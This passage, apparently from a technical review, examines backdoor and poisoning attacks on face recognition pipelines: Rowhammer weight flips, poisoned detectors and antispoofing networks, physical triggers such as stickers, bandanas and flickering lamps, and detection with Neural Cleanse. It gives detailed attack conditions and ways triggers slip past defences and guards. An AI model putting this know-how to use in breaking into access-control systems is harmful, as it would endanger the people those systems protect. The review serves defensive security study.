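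An attacker can even change weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. If a program accesses certain rows of a chip rapidly enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. In a network that stores its weights as 8-bit integers, flipping just the top bit turns a weight of 5 into −123. The file on disk stays intact, so checking it would not reveal the change.

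*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reported the first backdoor planted this way on real hardware, in a small classifier of everyday objects. The backdoor worked on 94% of triggered images. Li, Meng and colleagues later reduced the number of flipped bits to one in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. But Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBBIN* that such results often come from one favourable chip. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are weak enough to flip, and they are in different places on every chip, so an attack that needs particular bits may fail on the next machine. Their attack starts from a map of the weak cells and fits the backdoor to them. It succeeded close to 90% of the time on three chips. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) extended it in *BridgeHammer* to computers whose main and graphics processors share memory, with an average success rate of 88.9%.

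In the two 2026 studies, the attacker has to run a program on the same physical machine as the network, know the network's weights, and have time to map the memory in advance. In *BridgeHammer*, the attacker must also be able to pause the recognition service at the right moments. A host doesn't need this method because it can replace the network's file. The method would suit another customer renting space on the same cloud machine, who is not one of the client's suppliers.

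None of these memory-fault experiments used a face network. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* reported the one-bit attack under a headline warning that it could make facial recognition fail, but Li's slides for *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* list only road signs and general object datasets. Those are all closed-set tasks, where the attacker only has to raise the score of one existing class. To attack an open-set extractor, the attacker would have to move the embeddings of different people close enough together to match, using only the few bits that are vulnerable to flipping.

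## Is one compromised network enough to defeat the whole pipeline?

The open-set attacks described so far all changed the feature extractor. In a complete system, the camera image first goes through a face detector and an antispoofing network, and a face with a trigger may not get past them. An attacker can also backdoor one of those two networks instead of the extractor.

### Backdoors in face detectors

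Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, attacked RetinaFace, a widely used face detector. RetinaFace starts from 16,800 boxes of fixed sizes and positions spread over the image. For each box, it outputs a confidence score, a rectangle and facial landmarks. Software then discards the boxes with low scores and removes duplicates.

In a face generation attack, the detector reports a face where there is only a trigger pattern. The attacker pastes the trigger at a random place in a training image and labels it as another face, with a box around the pattern and five evenly spaced landmarks inside. The method comes from BadDet, a 2022 attack on detectors of everyday objects.

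A landmark shift attack moves the landmarks of a real face. The attacker puts the trigger on every face in a training image and rotates the labelled landmarks by a fixed angle. Suppose the eyes are at (−20, 15) and (20, 15), in pixels from the middle of the face. A rotation of 30 degrees moves them to about (−25, 3) and (10, 23). The alignment software turns the picture until those two points are level, so an upright face reaches the later networks tilted by 30 degrees. A reviewer would have trouble noticing such labels without drawing them on the images, because they are coordinates and not names.

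In their study of complete pipelines, Le Roux and colleagues repeated both attacks, placing patches on 10% of the training images or stripes on 5%. Fifteen of their sixteen backdoored detectors responded to the trigger between 76.6% and 99.6% of the time, and the other did not learn it. On ordinary faces, the precision of every backdoored detector was at most half a percentage point below that of a clean one. For the landmark attack, a response to the trigger means only that the predicted landmarks were closer to the attacker's positions than to the correct ones.

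### Backdoors in antispoofing networks

Le Roux and colleagues attacked antispoofing by adding triggers to training images of spoofs and relabelling those images as "live". All eight networks trained this way accepted at least 99.9% of spoofs with the trigger when tested alone. Their review lists only two earlier attacks on antispoofing, both against rebroadcast detection, the task of recognising a face replayed on a screen. The 2019 attack used the video's brightness as its trigger. The 2023 attack used changes in colour over time and left the labels correct.

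Clean-label poisoning suits antispoofing better than recognition. With it, an attacker can make a spoof pass as live by altering live photographs of anybody, but can pass as the company director only by altering the director's photographs.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) used this in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. Their trigger is one particular spoof, a certain picture of a person's face on a screen. They used a network designed to disguise people's identities in photographs to embed the spoof's features in pictures of live faces with little visible change. The aim is for the antispoofing network to learn that those features mean "live".

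| Dataset and antispoofing network | Poisoning rate | Average error before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7%, 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6%, 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4%, 8.0% | 43.3% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues describe STDN's error as almost unchanged, but by their own figures it rose by half, which a client might well notice. STDN had also been trained only on printed photographs, never on pictures shown on a screen. In another test, on SiW, they could not raise the attack success rate against STDN without making it less accurate. The main obstacle is that an attacker would have to supply half or more of the training data. One advantage of the attack is that the extractor needs no backdoor if the chosen picture shows someone who is enrolled, because the picture really is of that person.

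### Survival through twenty pipelines

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofing networks and five feature extractors into 20 pipelines. They tested 15 attack scenarios, each with at most one backdoored network. For test images, they used 2,048 live images of 256 people from the CelebA-Spoof dataset, or 2,048 spoofs when the backdoor was in the antispoofing network. This gave about 2.1 million pairs of different people. They added each trigger to the original image, so the pipeline cropped, resized and straightened it along with the face.

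Their measure is the survival rate, the share of triggered attempts that pass every stage and end in a false match:

$$\text{survival rate}=\text{detection precision}\times\text{antispoofing acceptance}\times\text{false match rate}$$

Detection precision is high when the detector finds most of the faces and reports few that aren't there. Antispoofing acceptance is the share of detected faces that the network classifies as live. The false match rate is measured on pairs of different people who both carry the trigger and have passed the earlier stages.

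In one pipeline, a landmark shift backdoor in the detector, triggered by stripes, had a survival rate of about 93.4% (97.4% at the detector × 97.6% at the antispoofing network × 98.3% at the extractor), even though the other two networks were clean. With a clean detector and a patch backdoor in the extractor, the same pipeline had a survival rate of about 19.8% (99.0% × 20.5% × 97.8%). The extractor matched nearly every pair it received, but the clean antispoofing network had already rejected about four out of five faces.

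The formula counts detection and antispoofing once, although both the accomplice and the impostor have to pass them in the two-step attack. The survival rate is therefore closest to the impostor's chance of success once the accomplice has enrolled. If each had one attempt and their results were independent, the whole attack would succeed about 4% of the time with the patch and 89% with the landmark shift. Letting the accomplice keep trying to enrol would close most of the gap between these figures and the survival rates.

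The next table gives the lowest and highest survival rates among the ten pipelines that contain each antispoofing network. The detector rows cover solid patches and the stronger of two stripe versions.

| Backdoored network | Attack | Pipelines with AENet | Pipelines with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Landmark shift, stripes | 81.7–93.9% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Detector | Landmark shift, patch | 10.7–32.2% | 0.2–0.8% |
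| Detector | Face generation, stripes | 68.3–72.3% | 72.9–84.1% |
| Detector | Face generation, patch | 31.8–43.1% | 1.9–4.4% |
| Antispoofing | Stripes | 19.3–91.5% | 18.5–84.9% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 20.0–68.0% | 15.0–54.0% |
| Antispoofing | Patch | 0.2–4.9% | 0.4–8.8% |
| Extractor | Changed labels, stripes | 35.9–78.3% | 34.8–68.6% |
| Extractor | Changed labels, patch | 17.7–19.9% | 19.8–20.8% |
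| None | Adversarial mask | 21.9–23.8% | 24.3–26.3% |

The same backdoor can hijack one pipeline and fail in another, so Le Roux and colleagues' conclusion that a single backdoor is enough holds only for some combinations. In the landmark shift attack with stripes, AENet accepted over 96% of the misaligned faces while MobileNetV2 accepted about 2%, although both networks had trained on the same data. A client who required both to accept a face would have stopped this attack but turned away more live users. The face generation attack with stripes would have been harder to stop, since each network accepted most of the fake faces.

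The detector is sometimes a better target than the extractor, because a backdoor in the detector controls what the other two networks receive. In a face generation attack, they receive a picture of the trigger pattern. The accomplice enrols the pattern and the impostor shows it again, so a clean extractor matches the two pictures much as it would match two photographs of one person. The antispoofing network has to classify every picture as live or spoof, even one that contains no face, and AENet classified nearly three quarters of the striped squares as live. A client could make this attack harder by refusing any picture with two detected faces, but that wouldn't help if the attacker's own face were hidden.

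Defences designed for extractors would also miss a compromised detector. Early Identity Pruning, which the team tested on extractors, removes suspicious identities from the training data, but a detector's training data has no identities to remove.

### Problems in the published tables

One column of the pipeline results seems to have the wrong heading. It is labelled as the antispoofing network's false rejection rate on clean faces, but the figures make more sense as acceptance rates. Read that way, AENet passes 96.0% of live faces and, in the rows that use spoofs, 8% to 21% of those without a trigger. When Le Roux and colleagues tested AENet alone, it wrongly rejected 2.8% of live faces and wrongly accepted 2.8% of spoofs at the threshold where the two rates are equal, so a 96% rejection rate is implausible. If the column does show acceptance rates, MobileNetV2 passes about 85% of live faces,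 and roughly one genuine user in seven would have to try again.

The extractor's column for clean faces has the same heading and probably the same fault. One extractor failed in training and matched nearly everybody, so its false rejection rate should be near zero, but the column lists it as over 98%. If the column actually holds false match rates, the clean extractors matched between about 0.7% and 14% of ordinary pairs of different people. Those rates are far higher than the 1 in 1,000 that a client might require, and a stricter matching threshold would lower at least some of the survival rates.

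With a quality check before antispoofing, the patch's survival rate was 51.3% (99.0% × 90.3% × 59.4% × 96.6%), compared with 19.8% without it. An extra check should not raise survival. In the main results, only 20.5% of patched faces passed antispoofing. Even if all of those were among the 90.3% with acceptable quality, at most 22.7% of the faces that passed the quality check could have passed antispoofing, but the reported rate was 59.4%. The false match rate for stripes also differs, at 49.8% instead of 95.3%. The two experiments must have used different images, triggers or networks, so comparing them can't show whether a quality check helps.

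The headings and quality figures are unchanged in the January 2026 version, which followed the paper's acceptance at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning.

### How much does the backdoor itself contribute?

Stripes survive the pipeline better than patches partly because they cover the whole face. The backdoored AENet accepted 99.9% of spoofs with a patch when tested alone, but only 43.3% in the pipeline, where cropping and resizing can move and blur the patch. Any crop of a striped face still contains stripes, and acceptance stayed at 97.7%. The team also computed a trigger to activate one particular neuron. It did worst, with acceptance falling from 100% to 7%, about the same as for spoofs with no trigger.

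When the backdoor is in the extractor, the loss comes from the clean AENet, which passed 79.4% of live faces with stripes but only 20.5% of those with a patch. Distortion is not the cause, since the extractor still matched 97.8% of patched pairs. Le Roux and colleagues don't test why AENet rejects so many patched faces, but a sharp-edged square of random dots may resemble the flaws that the network learned to detect in spoofs.

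Stripes also help an attacker without any tampering, because clean extractors match many different people who have stripes on their faces. The study has no result for stripes on an untampered pipeline, but its other results allow an estimate. With a clean MobileNetV1 detector and a clean AENet, detection precision for striped faces was 94.2% and acceptance was 79.4%. The clean extractors' false match rates come from the tests of backdoored antispoofing networks, and were measured on spoofs rather than live faces. Multiplying these three figures gives the estimates in the third column below.

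| Extractor | False match rate with stripes, clean extractor | Estimated survival, nothing backdoored | Survival, extractor backdoored | Survival, detector backdoored (landmark shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 66.6% | 50% | 71.9% | 82.9% |
| IRSE50 | 21.0% | 16% | 35.9% | 92.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | 89.6% | 67% | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| ResNet50 | 64.7% | 48% | 71.5% | 93.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 95.5% | 71% | 71.6% | 93.9% |

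On RobFaceNet and MobileFaceNet, the backdoor in the extractor adds almost nothing to the effect stripes would probably have alone. The best evidence that one compromised network can defeat two clean ones comes from IRSE50, the most accurate of the five extractors and the least affected by stripes. With IRSE50, the backdoored detector raised survival from an estimated 16% to 92.3%.

The same estimate for a patch is about 0.6% on an untampered pipeline with MobileFaceNet, compared with 19.8% when the extractor has a backdoor. The patch survives less often than stripes, but nearly all of its success comes from the backdoor.

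Some backdoors that worked on a single network mostly failed in the pipeline. With weaker stripes, the landmark backdoor in the smaller detector worked 87.3% of the time when tested alone. In the pipeline with AENet and MobileFaceNet, it hardly moved the landmarks, and the survival rate was 7.8%. The extractors trained on patched faces with shuffled labels matched at least 99.9% of different people wearing the patch when tested alone. In the pipelines, four of the five matched at most 13%, about as many as clean extractors did with a similar patch, and the fifth had failed in training. These results make the attack less promising for someone who buys expired web domains, because the labels on those images would be scattered in a similar way.

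For antispoofing backdoors, the survival rate leaves out the most obvious attack, which is to hold up a photograph of the victim. It counts matches between spoofs of two different people, as if an accomplice had enrolled with a photograph of somebody. An attacker who can get a photograph past the antispoofing network would normally use one of the victim, and the extractor would match it correctly, so the attacker would need no accomplice.

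The patch greatly increased the number of spoofs that reached the extractor, although its rates in the survival table are no higher than 8.8%. If the clean column does contain acceptance rates, the patch raised acceptance from 19% to 43% in one AENet pipeline and from 15% to 74% in the corresponding MobileNetV2 pipeline. Those figures are closer than the survival rates to the chance of success with the victim's photograph, as long as the patch doesn't spoil the match, which the study did not test.

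### The same fraud without a backdoor

The mask in the last row of the survival table is a version of the face covering from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*. An insider wears the covering to enrol, and an impostor wears it later. The paper calls this a Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), although nobody tampers with a network.

The researchers behind FIBA began by covering parts of the face in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the embeddings in a pair much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. An extractor seems to rely on a small part of the face to tell people apart. FIBA replaces such a part with a pattern that is the same for everyone, and computes the pattern by minimising

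$$-L_{\text{similarity}}+a\,L_{\text{smooth}}+b\,L_{\text{edge}}+c\,L_{\text{appearance}}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. The similarity term is the average cosine between the insider wearing the pattern and other people wearing it. The smoothness term keeps neighbouring pixels alike, so that a printer can reproduce the colours. The edge term softens the outline, to avoid software that looks for patches. The last term uses a separate network to keep the disguised faces alike in appearance, as a substitute for the antispoofing network, which the attacker can't get hold of.

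The attacker doesn't need the target system's extractor either. In one set of tests, the researchers computed patterns on one extractor and tried them on five others, with a cosine threshold of 0.35. Different people wearing the pattern matched the insider between 52% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the extractor and the photographs. Without the pattern, the rate was at most 1.6%. The study also reports a success rate of up to 100% against commercial devices that check for a live face, though this best case gives little idea of the usual result.

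Le Roux and colleagues calculated their own version of the survival rate using clean extractors different from the ones they attacked. With AENet and MobileFaceNet, the mask backdoor had a survival rate of 23.6% (97.6% × 24.9% × 97.1%), compared with 19.8% for the patch backdoor. The mask did slightly better than the patch in all 20 pipelines. A backdoored extractor with a mask pattern as its trigger reached 19.7%.

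A patch backdoor therefore gives the attacker a trigger that a guard is less likely to notice, but no better chance of success. However, there may be no guard. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* surveyed 73 users of face recognition and found that they were rarely supervised when they enrolled or afterwards. Where nobody is watching, an attacker has little reason to compromise a supplier in order to use a patch.

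### Better antispoofing, or a second backdoor

The antispoofing networks in these pipelines only classify single images as live or spoof. Le Roux and colleagues name this as one of their main limitations, since they had little access to companies' private datasets and expert methods. AENet and MobileNetV2 stopped about four out of five patched faces before they reached a backdoored extractor, and a commercial system might stop more. But the two networks reacted in opposite ways to misaligned faces, so it is hard to predict how a third would behave. A client would have to test its own pipeline on images that include misaligned faces and meaningless patterns.

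The study also never put two backdoors in one pipeline. If the supplier of the antispoofing network had made it accept every face with the patch, the survival rate of the extractor's patch backdoor would rise from 19.8% to about 97% (99.0% × 97.8%). An attacker would have to compromise either two suppliers or one that sells the client the complete system.

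## Do triggers work on a real person in front of a camera?

In most of the experiments so far, software added the same pixels to every image file. A real object looks different each time a camera records it, because lighting changes its colours, a turn of the head changes its shape, fingers or hair can cover part of it, and blur and compression remove fine detail. In *FIDA*, Chen and colleagues expect make-up and accessories to survive these changes better than fine patterns, but add that size alone doesn't prove that they will.

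Alignment corrects some of these changes. It makes a sticker on the cheek the same size however far away the person stands, but the size of a note held in front of the face still varies with distance. If the face is 50 centimetres from the camera and the note is 10 centimetres closer, the note looks 25% larger than it would against the skin. If the face is one metre away and the gap is the same, the note looks only 11% larger.

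### Seven objects on ten people

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues ran the main study of worn triggers, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. For each object, they labelled the photographs of people wearing it with one target person's name. They then retrained the last layers of three face networks on these photographs mixed with clean ones. The networks were closed-set, with only ten names to choose from, so without a backdoor they named the target about 10% of the time.

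| Object | Attack success rate: VGG16 / DenseNet / ResNet50 | Clean accuracy: VGG16 / DenseNet / ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% / 96% / 98% | 98% / 90% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 94% / 100% | 100% / 99% / 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% / 95% / 99% | 99% / 92% / 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% / 95% / 99% | 99% / 93% / 90% |
| White tape | 98% / 81% / 95% | 98% / 94% / 97% |
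| Bandana | 98% / 98% / 99% | 100% / 94% / 100% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% / 85% / 58% | 92% / 63% / 89% |

These figures are for a poisoning rate of 25%, which few attackers could reach. In a weaker version of the attack, the attacker supplied photographs of 10 of the 75 people, and a quarter of those photographs showed the object. Sunglasses, bandanas and both tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for stickers and 68% for tape.

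Ordinary camera faults gave the client little protection against the triggers. When Wenger and colleagues blurred or compressed the test photographs, or added noise to them, the sunglasses and bandana often still activated the backdoor after clean accuracy had visibly dropped. They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the faces taken from the video.

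The attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. Networks trained on digitally added sunglasses and bandanas responded about as well to the real objects. Edited images alone failed in the 2017 test with real glasses, but that attacker added at most 200 images to a far larger dataset, while Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of theirs.

### Why earrings failed

Earrings are about the same size as the tattoos, so size doesn't explain the difference. Wenger and colleagues found that the networks based their decisions mostly on the face itself, and tested this by moving the objects digitally. Moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised attack success on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving objects from the face to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

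The researchers conclude that triggers worn off the face fail, but DenseNet failed in a different way. It still identified people with sunglasses at the neck as the target every time, but its accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell to 82%. They suggest that such a network links facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target, and so misidentifies people who aren't wearing a trigger.

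The training method may also have contributed, because the early layers had learned to recognise faces before the earring images were introduced, and retraining left those layers unchanged. A network trained on poisoned data throughout might detect earrings. In an open-set pipeline, however, alignment would remove much of the area beside and below the face. Le Roux and colleagues' design places the eyes 40% of the image's width apart. Adults' eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so the aligned image covers a square about 16 centimetres wide and ends near the chin.

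### Hats that set off a bandana backdoor

Shops sell many objects that resemble any given trigger, and people wearing them can set off the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 accessories other than the bandana used as the trigger, and more than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. A client would soon notice if the system kept identifying people in hats as the director.

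The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, and only one of 15 other pairs ever set it off. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network not to associate glasses in general with the target. After the team removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. An attacker can deliberately make a trigger more selective by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Adding photographs of five other bandanas greatly reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

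### Four defences against worn objects

Wenger and colleagues tested four published defences on the backdoored networks, except those with the earring trigger. The table shows the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of images with the trigger that each of the other three defences caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
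|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Retraining after removing the images that spectral signatures caught lowered attack success by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, which made it useless in practice. STRIP's blending obscured real objects more than it obscured bright digital patterns.

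Wenger and colleagues attribute the first two failures to the use of real objects. Both defences rely on a network's internal values differing between faces with and without the object, but the values were similar. The poisoning rate may have contributed just as much. With ten people and 25% poisoning, about 77% of the photographs labelled as the target were poisoned, and both defences look for an unusual minority within a label. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the defences would perform against a few hundred photographs of people in sunglasses. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, have since designed a search specifically for wearable triggers.

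### How exact does a trigger have to be?

*Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) measured how much a trigger can differ from the version used in training and still work. The tests used the backdoored VGG-Face network from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, whose trigger is a computed square pattern. Unaltered, the pattern worked on 89% of photographs of people the network was trained to recognize and on nearly all photographs of other people. The researchers then altered the pattern in one way at a time.

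Moving the pattern and covering part of it were among the changes that lowered the attack's success rate most. Shrinking the pattern lowered it much more than enlarging it did. Covering the pattern's middle or upper left had more effect than covering the same area at its outer edge or lower right. Sharpening or softening the pattern had almost no effect, and saving the finished picture as a JPEG usually changed the success rate by no more than one percentage point. Some changes helped the attacker, such as more contrast or a position nearer the centre of the picture. Changes too slight to see never brought the success rate below 50%.

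This pattern worked best in photographs where it didn't touch the face, which seems to contradict the result with earrings. But the faces in those photographs were small, and even the untampered network had trouble recognising them. The attacker had also computed the pattern to produce a strong reaction in the network, whereas the earrings were ordinary ones.

Eight volunteers then held a printed copy of the trigger beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed trigger worked about as often as the digital version in the same positions, although the network's confidence scores were usually lower. A red frame on the screen showed the volunteers where to hold the trigger, but an impostor at a door would not have this guide.

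Pasquini and Böhme also tested a backdoored network that estimates people's ages. Even when they covered the trigger completely, the network chose the attacker's target age group at least 40% of the time, because the poisoning had turned nearly all of its ordinary mistakes into that answer. A physical trigger's success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with how often the network gives the target answer for the same people without the trigger.

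### Printed patterns and sticky notes

Neither of these studies tested an open-set system. Le Roux and colleagues did, using a webcam and printed or handheld triggers. Their face generation attack, in which the detector classifies a pattern as a face, worked reliably when the pattern was printed on paper, with a survival rate above 95% if the accomplice and the impostor both managed to show the same pattern.

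The landmark shift attack was much less stable. The detector flickered between the correct landmarks and the attacker's, and the team didn't calculate a survival rate. On image files, this attack had reached 93.4% in the pipeline with AENet and MobileFaceNet, the highest of any attack there. The digital results are therefore a poor guide to which attack works best in front of a camera.

For the sticky-note attack, Le Roux and colleagues photographed a beige note 20 times, held in a hand at different angles. They added these pictures to training faces with random variations so that the extractor would learn to recognise the note under changing conditions. The backdoor worked every time on image files. For the physical test, they photographed ten people nine times over two days and ran the images through a pipeline with a clean detector and a clean antispoofing network. The success rate was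 about 70% on the same day and 20% across days, a drop the team attributes to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The note stopped working when someone:

- covered two or more of its sides with a hand
- crossed it out with a pen
- drew over two or more of its sides
- drew a large circle on it
- squeezed it so that light fell unevenly across it

The backdoor seems to need clean edges and a large area of plain beige. An impostor can practise holding the note properly but can't control the light on the day the accomplice enrols.

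The test had a little over 50 pairs of images per day. A result of 70% would be consistent with a true rate from about 57% to 83% if those pairs were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because the same ten people appear in many of them. The 20% figure depends on a single change from one day to the next, and a third day could have given a very different result.

Le Roux and colleagues also don't report how often the note made people match on an untampered extractor. Their small digital patch did so up to 12% of the time, and a note hides more of the face. The same-day result is high enough that the backdoor probably explains most of it, but some of the 20% may have other causes.

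### A flickering lamp

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, used light as the trigger. Many phone cameras read an image one line at a time. If a lamp switches on and off hundreds of times a second, some lines record it on and others off, which leaves stripes across the photograph. People can't see flicker much above 70 times a second, so the room looks normal. In one of the team's settings, the lamp flashes 345 times a second and the camera reads 75,000 lines a second, so the stripes repeat about every 217 lines.

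The attacker installs the lamp where the victim will enrol, so the victim's enrolment photograph has stripes on it. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp to produce a matching photograph. One version of the attack needs a system that retrains on newly registered faces. The other works on open-set verification systems and affects only the stored embedding, not the network. Replacing the network with a clean copy therefore wouldn't help the client, but enrolling the victim again under ordinary light would.

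Li and colleagues first added simulated coloured stripes to image files and allowed each attacker three attempts. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on a public network called SphereFace, 88% on Baidu's commercial service and 85% on a service identified in the paper as Clarify. These rates are consistent with Le Roux and colleagues' finding that stripes can make clean extractors match different people.

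With real lamps half a metre from the phone, success fell to between 10% and 40% across two phone models. Only five people took part, making ten pairs, so each 10% is a single pair. In a test on one phone with SphereFace, success was 20% at one metre and zero at 1.5 metres. Li and colleagues suggest that camera noise and automatic exposure changed the stripes between photographs.

Software that removes stripes reduced the simulated attack's success rate on SphereFace from 82% to 53%, but it also reduced how often the system accepted the victims themselves, from 92% to 89%. Rejecting every striped photograph would turn away honest users too, since fluorescent lights can cause stripes in photographs from some cameras.

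### Border gates, doors and phones

These triggers are less useful where staff can see the person using them. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives Australia's SmartGates, which are automated passport gates, as an example of face recognition in public infrastructure. At a gate like this, staff nearby can stop someone who holds up a note. The reference photograph also usually comes from a passport, and passport rules normally forbid sunglasses and bandanas in photographs.

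A guard who watches only the gate would miss the attack described in *UniID* (2024). In this attack, an insider wears a specially computed patch once, at enrolment, and several chosen attackers can later pass with nothing on their faces. The patch has to suit those particular attackers, however, and *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* reports that the attack's success rate drops almost to zero with ten of them.

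Even an officer supervising enrolment would miss the flickering lamp, because the victim wears nothing unusual and the light looks steady. To guard against this attack, the client would also have to control the room's lighting and look at the photographs the camera took.

Office doors often have no guard, and some door devices let people enrol by uploading a photograph. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* tested its printed face covering, which needs no backdoor, on three such devices that check for a live face. Five volunteers each tried to pass as five enrolled insiders and could adjust the covering up to three times. They succeeded in all 25 cases on one device and in 5 of 25 on the most resistant. When they also wore ordinary face masks, they succeeded in all 25 cases on every device, because the masks hid most of the remaining differences between their faces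 and the insiders'. A client can make this attack harder by setting the device to prompt people to remove their masks.

On a personal phone, the owner has little reason to join a two-step attack, since sharing the passcode would be easier. The lamp is a more realistic threat there because its victim is an owner who enrols honestly. Some phone apps also display an outline that keeps every face at about the same distance from the camera, so the attacker can more easily reproduce the victim's photograph.

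## Can the client find a backdoor by examining the delivered network?

A client who has a network's weights but not its training data can search for a pattern that acts as a trigger, or look for something unusual in the weights.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposes detecting a backdoor by measuring how much photographs must be changed to make the network identify everyone as the same person. Making a clean network mistake every employee for the accountant would require repainting much of each photograph, but if the network has a backdoor, a small sticker is enough to make it identify everyone as the director. The client doesn't know the sticker or the target, so for each name it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that name to everybody. If one name needs a far smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the backdoor's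 target.

The search uses a mask $M$ and a pattern $T$, much like the formula for adding a trigger to an image. For each name $t$, it minimises

$$\sum_{x}\ell\bigl(t,\,f((1-M)\otimes x+M\otimes T)\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}$$

where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $x$ runs over clean photographs. The first part is low when the network gives the name $t$ to the altered photographs. The second part adds up the mask, whose entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern replaces. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, to keep the mask small while the pattern still works on more than 99% of the photographs.

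The client now has one pattern size $s_t$ per name and has to decide which sizes are abnormally small. Wang and colleagues compare each size's distance from the median with the typical distance:

$$\text{score}_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_k|s_k-\operatorname{median}(s)|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the typical distance comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The client flags a name if its score is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

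Suppose a company has seven employees. The smallest patterns cover 190, 195, 200, 205, 210 and 220 pixels for six of them, and 60 for the director. The median is 200. The distances from the median are 10, 5, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 140, and the median of these distances is 10. The director's score is 140/14.8, or 9.4, far above the cutoff. The employee with the 190-pixel pattern scores only 0.7.

The original experiments included four face networks with backdoors. Wang and colleagues backdoored two of them themselves, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two were VGG-Face networks from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, with computed triggers that cover 7% of the image.

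| Network and trigger | Names | Trigger size in pixels | Reconstructed size | Innocent names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, white square | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| YouTube Face, white square | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| VGG-Face, computed square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| VGG-Face, computed watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

All four targets scored above 3, and no name in the clean versions of these networks scored above 2. On the YouTube network, the client would have learned that something was wrong but been left with 24 possible targets. If pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 names would fall below the cutoff by chance, so this many false alarms is unsurprising.

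The search found the white squares in the right corner. For the computed triggers, it found much smaller patterns elsewhere in the image that set off the same backdoor. A client can therefore identify the target without learning what the attacker will wear.

The search takes longer when there are more names. On one graphics processor, it took 14.6 seconds per name on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in all. A quicker version stops early, then finishes the search only for the 100 most suspicious names and 100 random ones. It took 1.3 hours, still found the target and wrongly flagged 9 names, compared with 23 in the full search. On the VGG-Face networks, the full search can take 17 days. At that speed per name, searching a network trained on the 85,000 people in MS1MV2 would take one processor about 18 months.

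### Triggers that the search can miss

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being much smaller than any pattern that would fool a clean network. Wang and colleagues tested this by enlarging a white square trigger. They could detect squares covering 39% of the image on the YouTube network, but failed above about 19% on a network that recognizes 43 traffic signs. The more labels a network distinguishes, the larger the pattern needed to make it assign every image to a label that has no backdoor, so even a large trigger is small by comparison.

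A faint trigger can be large in this sense without being conspicuous. The stripes that Le Roux and colleagues spread over a 112 × 112 face at 30% strength have a mask total of about 3,760, compared with 225 for their patch of coloured dots. That total is equivalent to fully covering 30% of the image, which lies between the two limits for white squares, so size alone doesn't show whether the search would miss the stripes. But Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, say Neural Cleanse can miss blended and warped triggers.

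The method is even less suited to facial features used as triggers, because no single pattern at fixed positions can reproduce a smile or make-up on every face. The search may find only a large pattern, as it did with generated make-up, or fail to identify the target, as it did for seven of the eight networks in *FaceHack*.

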